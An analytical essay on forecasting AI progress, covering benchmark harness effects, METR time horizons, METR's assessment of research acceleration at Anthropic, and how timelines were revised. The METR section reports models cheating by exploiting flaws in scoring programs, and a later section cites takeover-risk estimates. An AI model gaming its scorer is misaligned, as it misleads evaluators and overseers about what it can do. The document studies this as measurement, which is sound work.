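OpenAI's progress looks much faster to a forecaster who mixes scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. The change of harness accounts for 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain. Astra was still a large advance on this test, scoring 55 points higher than Sol when both used the Standard harness.

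Better harnesses help other models too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of similar features on GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, Astra's near-perfect score doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

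ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what customers can do with a model, because they can use the same features. For a trend line, using the same harness for every point matters most.

### Time horizons when a model cheats

METR's time horizon depends on a similar choice about how to count attempts in which a model cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

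An example shows how the differences become so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. Four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. The model's success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, METR's formula turns these rates into 50% horizons of 10, 22 and 43 hours.

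METR also corrected its statistical model in March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The table shows the doubling time each figure implies, counting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025.

| Model and choice | Horizon | Doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 before the correction | 14.5 hours | 99 days |
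| Opus 4.6 after the correction | 12 hours | 109 days |
| Opus 4.6, lower end of its interval | 5 hours | 204 days |
| Opus 4.6, upper end of its interval | 66 hours | 57 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shortest horizon | 11.3 hours | about 160 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, middle horizon | 71 hours | about 80 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, longest horizon | over 270 hours | under 60 days |

The correction changes the doubling time by only a tenth. The shortage of long tasks matters far more, and it is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that most of METR's tasks took eight hours or less and that METR was building longer ones. Any horizon above eight hours depends on a few tasks, and Metavert reports that at least 16% of the successes on tasks longer than that were illegitimate.

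A trend fitted to many models changes less than these two-point comparisons do. Suppose ten models come out 60 days apart, with horizons that double every 120 days, and the last model falls on the trend line at 11.3 hours. Raising that model's horizon to 71 hours shortens the fitted doubling time to 93 days, and raising it to 270 hours shortens the doubling time to 80 days.

The scoring rule can also change which company seems to be ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6 if its time horizon is 11.3 hours, but more than 20 times ahead if it is 270 hours. The shortest horizon is the safest for forecasting useful work, since cheating doesn't show that a model could have done the task. It may be too strict, because a model that cheated might have been able to succeed honestly. METR didn't consider its June figures robust.

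### Large models and efficient ones

Suppose a new model performs as well as its rivals' models would with five times as much compute. Its developer may have used five times as much compute or found methods five times as efficient. Either would add 0.55 to the log-odds of the model's score in Mertens and colleagues' equation, so the score alone isn't enough to determine which happened.

If a developer doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware:

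training compute = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed used × training time

A training run that uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If outsiders know only that the company used between 50,000 and 200,000 chips for between 60 and 120 days, the total could be anything from 1 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. That eightfold range corresponds to 0.71 in log-odds, about as much as all the shared progress Mertens and colleagues found between late 2022 and early 2025.

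For closed models released in 2026, Epoch AI can still measure performance, and it can estimate a company's total compute from its spending and its chips. The total sets an upper limit on any one training run, but doesn't show how the company divided it between models and experiments. Estimating a particular model's compute from the long-run trend in training runs assumes that its developer followed the trend, which is what a forecaster wants to test. Estimates are much better for open-weight models whose developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens.

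### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An evaluator with access to a company's records can avoid this guesswork. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

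METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on the AECI, which relies heavily on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

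The five-month jump at Mythos Preview would by itself give a ratio of about 1.4 over that year. For the ratio to reach 1.9, the newest models must be almost 11 months ahead of the old trend. METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 did not include those models and gave a ratio of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

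thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a one-time step at Mythos Preview was a defensible reading of the public models, but that the internal models rule it out. They do make a level shift less likely. However, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

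METR's access helped most in identifying what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which outsiders could not have established. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's, since Anthropic could have increased other inputs without speeding up the growth of training compute.

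The 80% figure is much less certain than the finding about compute. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR acknowledged that it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the AECI concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, since the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

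Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing the causes could help other companies go faster.

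Anthropic's public account was also more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Privately, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

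### OpenAI's research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that the agents its staff use were succeeding at increasingly complex tasks, but warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures. The November update estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

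Success also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in the tasks researchers choose to delegate. For example, if monitoring rose from 20% to 50% of a mix of these two kinds of work, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the model. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

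Naam bases his case against the benchmark trends on these data and similar data from Google. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. The time horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

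Part of the gap comes from the choice of comparison group. METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, but a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. If the comparison group accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, or about seven months.

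The measured growth rate also depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises from 13 minutes to 16 over the same period, and at that rate it would take about a year and a half to double. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of the published data, but they are consistent with Naam's claim that highly reliable work is improving slowly.

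METR and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had already accepted part of Naam's argument. Naam credits METR with recognising the gap and working on better tests, and says the AI Futures Project had warned that benchmark times might differ greatly from times in real work. The AI Futures Project nevertheless shortened its timelines after METR's report, according to thezvi. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. METR remarks that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than real-world effects, which suggests the opposite of Naam's data, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to weigh the two.

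### Whether either company represents the industry

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's public trend since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is only about 1.2 times the industry's. Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 compares the company with its own past, when it was behind the leaders, so it reflects Anthropic's own progress more than the frontier's.

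Applying either company's figure to the whole industry can greatly change a forecast. At the public trend of 14 points a year, a threshold 30 points away would be reached in 26 months. At OpenAI's speed it would take 22 months, and at 1.9 times the public trend, less than 14. METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers is a better starting point for an industry forecast, but it includes Anthropic's unreleased models and so may not match the progress of publicly released models.

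The task data are also hard to generalise. Naam's horizon for OpenAI is nearly twice the one for Google, and the two companies' researchers may delegate different work to their agents. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to tell whether its agents are improving at the same rate as OpenAI's.

### Checks that expose a measurement artefact

Comparing models on a common harness is the easiest way to check whether a lead comes only from the test setup. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows this because it covers both of its harnesses. If a new model is also well ahead with the Standard harness, as Astra was of GPT-5.6 Sol, the test setup doesn't fully explain the advance. A lead that disappears when rivals get equally good software is not a reason to revise a forecast of the industry trend.

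For time horizons, testers can publish the result under each rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats, and refit the trend each time. A forecast that changes little is safe to use, but one that moves from a doubling every 120 days to one every 80 needs a range that covers both. Knowing how often each company's models cheat would also help, because a rule that affects only one developer can make that developer look like an outlier. The same approach works for an index. At Anthropic, METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis.

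Claims based on unreleased models need outside replication, which becomes possible once the company releases those models or equally capable successors. Anthropic's old AECI trend was 13.6 points a year, so progress at 1.9 times that speed would be about 26 points a year, and the two trends would be about 12 points apart after one year. Epoch AI could detect a difference that large on its public index, even allowing for an imperfect match between the two scales.

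## How published timelines have responded to single events

Forecasters usually revise their dates before outside replication is finished, since replication takes months. Between August 2025 and November 2026, several well-known forecasters changed their timelines soon after a release or a report about one company. Some changed their probabilities by a few percentage points, and one moved a date by about three years. To judge whether they moved too far, we need a rule for how much one result should count.

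### How far one result should move a slope

Bayes' theorem gives a weighted average of the old estimate and the new one:

new slope = old slope + k × (slope implied by the new result − old slope)

k = u² / (u² + v²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the old slope estimate, and v is that of the slope estimate the new result implies. A noisy new result makes k small, so the estimate hardly moves.

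In the nine-model example, progress had run at 15 points a year, and the ninth model's jump implied 38. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the old slope is 3 points a year. Single scores scatter by about 1.5 points, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by 2.1 points. Over three months, that makes the new slope uncertain by 8.5 points a year. The weight on the new slope, k, is then 9 / (9 + 72), or 0.11, and the new estimate is 17.6 points a year. The table shows how the estimate changes if the next two models stay on the steeper line.

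| Evidence for 38 points a year | Uncertainty of that slope | k | New estimate | Months to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth model only | 8.5 | 0.11 | 17.6 | 20 |
| Tenth model agrees | 4.2 | 0.33 | 22.7 | 16 |
| Eleventh model agrees too | 2.7 | 0.56 | 27.8 | 13 |

At the old rate, gaining 30 points would take 24 months. One surprising model brings the date forward by three to four months, whereas taking the rate of 38 points a year at face value would bring it forward by more than 14.

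Even after two confirmations, the estimate is 10 points below the slope of the last four models' scores. An uncertainty of 3 makes a true slope of 38 almost impossible, so a forecaster who keeps seeing that slope should conclude that the old uncertainty was too small. The rule also assumes that only the slope can change. If the tenth and eleventh models showed a level shift instead, a line through the last four scores would still rise by 22 points a year, and the rule would give about 19, although progress was back at 15. Restarting the line at the ninth model would correct this.

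A good causal explanation justifies a faster response because it gives forecasters reason to think the old trend no longer applies. In the formula, it increases u, the forecaster's uncertainty. If u rises from 3 to 10, the ninth model alone moves the estimate to 28, which previously took three models in a row. OpenAI's reasoning models had such an explanation in late 2024, since rivals could copy the method and developers could keep putting more compute into it. Mythos Preview didn't, because Anthropic credited research that it kept secret. An explanation that someone thinks of only after seeing the score should count for much less, because people can easily find one for any score.

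### A longer forecast after a fast year

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be able to automate all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explains why he made his forecast longer even though progress was above trend. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But in January he had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring even faster progress, such as an 8-hour horizon by August, which didn't happen. Forecasters should update on how results differ from what they expected, and Greenblatt had expected progress to be faster than the trend.

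He also argued that much would have to happen before 2029. He gave a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, since the length of tasks it could complete would have to double every 96 days. His median estimate was that automating all research engineering would take about two years after that, and he thought automating the rest of AI research might take another three to eighteen months.

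By Bayes' theorem, a forecast should fall from 25% to 15% if the year's evidence was about half as likely in a world where automation arrives by 2029 as in one where it doesn't. That seems a fair reading of eight months without a large jump. When a reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of a single release, he replied in the comments at Redwood Research that the update mostly didn't come from GPT-5, which had only prompted him to write it up.

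The update was reasonable but moved in the wrong direction. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months, followed by a large though unreliable jump at the start of 2026. He then shortened his timelines, in steps much like those in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but he didn't treat that as much of an update, because some models are bound to be large jumps. He updated more when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He had also seen AI systems finish easily checked software projects that would take people months or years, which is a different kind of evidence from another horizon measurement.

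### New models and new assumptions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are harder to interpret because its forecasters often change both their data and their assumptions in the same update. Their main milestone in early 2026 was the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

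Kokotajlo and Lifland gave four main reasons for revising their timelines. They switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Finally, Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

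The update doesn't divide the shift among these reasons, but a simplified calculation gives a rough estimate. It assumes that the 80% horizon started at one hour and grew at a fixed rate. Three years of work is about 6,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year takes off another 6 months, or almost 9 if this change is made before the doubling time is shortened. The lower requirement therefore accounts for between a quarter and a third of the change, and the faster doubling time accounts for the rest. The project's own model is more complicated because it also includes AI speeding up research along the way, and its total shift was smaller than the 25 months here.

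Opus 4.6 made the measured trend faster and persuaded Kokotajlo that the milestone required a shorter time horizon. This isn't necessarily double counting, because a model's usefulness at work provides evidence about the requirement that its time horizon doesn't. But METR's estimate of that horizon was very imprecise, so it was a weak basis for either change. The faster doubling time was better supported because it rested on several models and re-examined older data. The update mentions a lower requirement only for Kokotajlo, yet Lifland's median moved about as far, partly because a faster trend saves more time when the milestone is further away.

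Changes to a forecasting model can move its forecast more than any AI release does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new version in December 2025 that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding. The switch moved the forecast two to three times as far as all the news of early 2026, which moved it earlier.

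Some of the movement in timelines comes from further thought rather than from events or models. In a comment under the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first described their coding median as closer to Kokotajlo's, then corrected this to close to Lifland's, which was two years later than Kokotajlo's. They attributed the change mostly to thinking about it more carefully.

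By August, after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the project's timelines had become only slightly shorter. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they had also found a method they preferred to time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs. They estimate the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtract one and extrapolate how the remainder doubles. If programmers work three times as fast with AI, the remainder is 2, and after one doubling it is 4, so they work five times as fast. The method avoids the need to choose a horizon but depends on measuring the speedup, which is difficult.

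### One company's jump as an input

Mythos Preview had a much larger effect on a projection that an independent writer published soon after its announcement. The writer took the middle of Anthropic's range of slope ratios, about 3, and assumed that the growth of time horizons would speed up by the same factor, cutting their doubling time from three months to one. With that doubling time and otherwise default settings, the AI Futures Project's model gave a date of about February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that can automate all AI research.

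This treats a jump between two models as a lasting rate of progress. Applying the updating rule to a jump of similar size raises the speed by only a sixth, which shortens a three-month doubling time to about 2.6 months. Later Claude models fitted a one-time shift in level, in which case the doubling time shouldn't have changed.

Later events also count against the one-month doubling time. The projection started from a horizon of 87 hours in April, so monthly doubling would have taken it past 11,000 hours in November. Naam reproduces Todd's estimate that the best models available that autumn could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, apparently at 80% reliability. Even if their 50% horizon was five times as long, it was at most 200 hours.

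The writer didn't think a one-month doubling time was likely and suspected that Mythos Preview was an outlier, so it would be unfair to call the projection a forecast. It is still a useful warning about such models, because changing the doubling time from one month to two moved the date by only six months, to August 2027. Someone who saw only the dates might think the two projections agreed well, despite the very large difference in their assumptions.

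### The reaction to METR's report

The largest revisions followed METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement that thezvi quotes, so his forecast moved by roughly three years. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

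This time, nearly all of the change came from the event. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the largest single reason for the change, and they left the settings of their main model as they were. They interpreted the report as showing that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that included this speedup, and compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

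| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Main model, given a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup per ECI point, extrapolated | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The five forecast dates agree quite closely, but they aren't independent, because most of the methods rely at least partly on what is happening at Anthropic. The earliest date is also sensitive to its inputs. It moves later if the model has to match a speedup of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, because that history implies slower growth.

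When a model has given a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong, and the update should allow for error in both. Suppose the August model's median speedup for November was 1.25, near the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that, according to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected for the year. Suppose also that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration has about a three-in-four chance of containing the true figure. Combining the two on a logarithmic scale, with the same rule as before, gives a speedup from AI of just under 1.4.

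METR's report did give a causal explanation, though, which a higher score alone doesn't. If AI is doing more of the research, and each model is better at it than the last, the acceleration should continue. The Indian Express quotes METR as having seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop it. If that argument doubles the forecaster's uncertainty about the old model, the combined estimate rises from 1.25 to 1.5, which is a large revision but still below 1.7. Anthropic's redactions make the explanation hard to check.

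thezvi thinks some of the shift was overdue because many people had failed to update earlier. thezvi points out that Anthropic had already put the speedup at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi also worries that some people had updated too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

OpenAI's figures for its own models, published after the update, are evidence against it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, on a metric similar to METR's, the pace of progress at OpenAI had risen only a little. A forecaster who moved a timeline by three years because of one company should have reversed part of that change because of the other, since OpenAI's data are better documented and the forecast is for whichever company reaches the milestone first. However,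 the second reason also supports giving weight to the evidence from Anthropic, because if only one developer's research speeds itself up, that developer may reach the milestone first.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, seemed to move even further. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), he estimated in September that there was a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. In the November lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, and compared it to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a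 one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a risk of takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

The 15% and the coin flip are answers to different questions. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of takeover if developers go at full speed, 10% if they take serious precautions, and a one-in-eight chance that they go at full speed. Their overall probability is 15%, so they could hold both views at once. Christiano has probably become more worried, because he also called the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies, but the published figures don't show by how much. He said he had no quantitative model behind them.

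METR's report can't be the whole cause either, because Christiano told journalists in October, before METR published, about problems he expected in the very near future. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes another of his reasons, a surge of AI results in mathematics during October that he thought surpassed the previous decade. He argued that machine learning is enough like mathematics for a similar surge to happen there, although it is messier and needs more compute. This is an analogy from a field where computers can check the answers, and it depends much less on any one company's index than the AI Futures Project's update does.

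### Whether caution has paid

The updating rule favours small changes to a forecast, but a forecast that changes little can still be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts and Todd also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have worked fairly well.

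A forecaster who believed strongly in the old trend would have been wrong repeatedly over that period, so a sensible value of u is probably larger now than it was in 2024. But 18 months is a single run of events, and the same forecaster would look better after a slowdown.

Changes in crowd forecasts are hard to link to particular events, which limits their use as a check on whether individuals overreact. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveys its expert panels in rounds, so a change between rounds could reflect one or more of the releases in that period. People on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, can revise their forecasts on any day, but the median also moves when the participants change. If a crowd forecast shifted in the same month as the AI Futures Project's, the crowd might be reacting to METR, to the AI Futures Project or to something else.

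### Methods for a trend that may have broken

Some of the methods economists use to forecast through oil shocks and policy changes also apply to AI forecasts. Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in the 1990s that economic forecasts fail badly mainly when the level of a series shifts. Their remedy, intercept correction, adds the latest forecast error to the next forecasts and leaves the slope unchanged. If the newest model is 5.8 points above the trend line, the forecaster raises the whole line by 5.8 points, or by half that as a compromise.

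M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied how much data from before a break to keep. The older scores bias the fitted line but also make it less noisy, so dropping them all can make forecasts worse. When nobody knows whether or when a break happened, one of their solutions is to fit the line over several periods and average the forecasts. In the nine-model example, with the earlier scores exactly on the old line, lines fitted to the last nine, six and three scores have slopes of 16.5, 18.3 and 26.6 points a year, which average 20.5.

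The table shows how far each method's forecast of the tenth model would miss, in points, leaving out noise.

| Forecast | If the ninth was an outlier | If the level shifted | If the slope changed to 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full intercept correction | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Half correction | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Average of three periods | 4.7 | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Full correction would have been the right choice for Anthropic's index after Mythos Preview. When the trend has not changed, however, it carries the latest model's random deviation into the next forecast. If scores scatter by 1.5 points around an unbroken trend, full correction raises the typical miss to 2.1 points. Averaging protects against a wrong guess about the date of a break, but a forecaster who knows the date can do better, and the shortest period adds a good deal of noise. Neither method helps much with a steep change in slope until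 more models come out.

No past scores exist for a pause that hasn't happened yet. The simplest approach is to publish two forecasts, one for a pause and one for no pause, along with the probability of a pause. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2027 without a pause, a 20% chance with one, and a 50% chance of a pause. The combined figure is 40%. If the leading developers then agree to pause, it falls to 20%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. A reader who saw only the combined figures would think that the forecaster had changed their mind about the technology. The AI Futures Project's November forecast is half of such a pair, since it assumes no substantial slowdown and doesn't cover what happens otherwise.

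Only one of the two forecasts, with a pause or without, can ever be tested. People may also misread the difference between them as the effect of a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts, which people usually want as answers to causal questions. Governments are more likely to impose a pause if models have just improved alarmingly fast, so AI may already be ahead of schedule in the futures that contain a pause. The forecast with a pause could then show an earlier date than the one without, even if pausing always delays progress. To avoid this, the forecaster has to imagine a pause that begins for an unrelated reason, such as a court ruling, and estimate how far the date would move.
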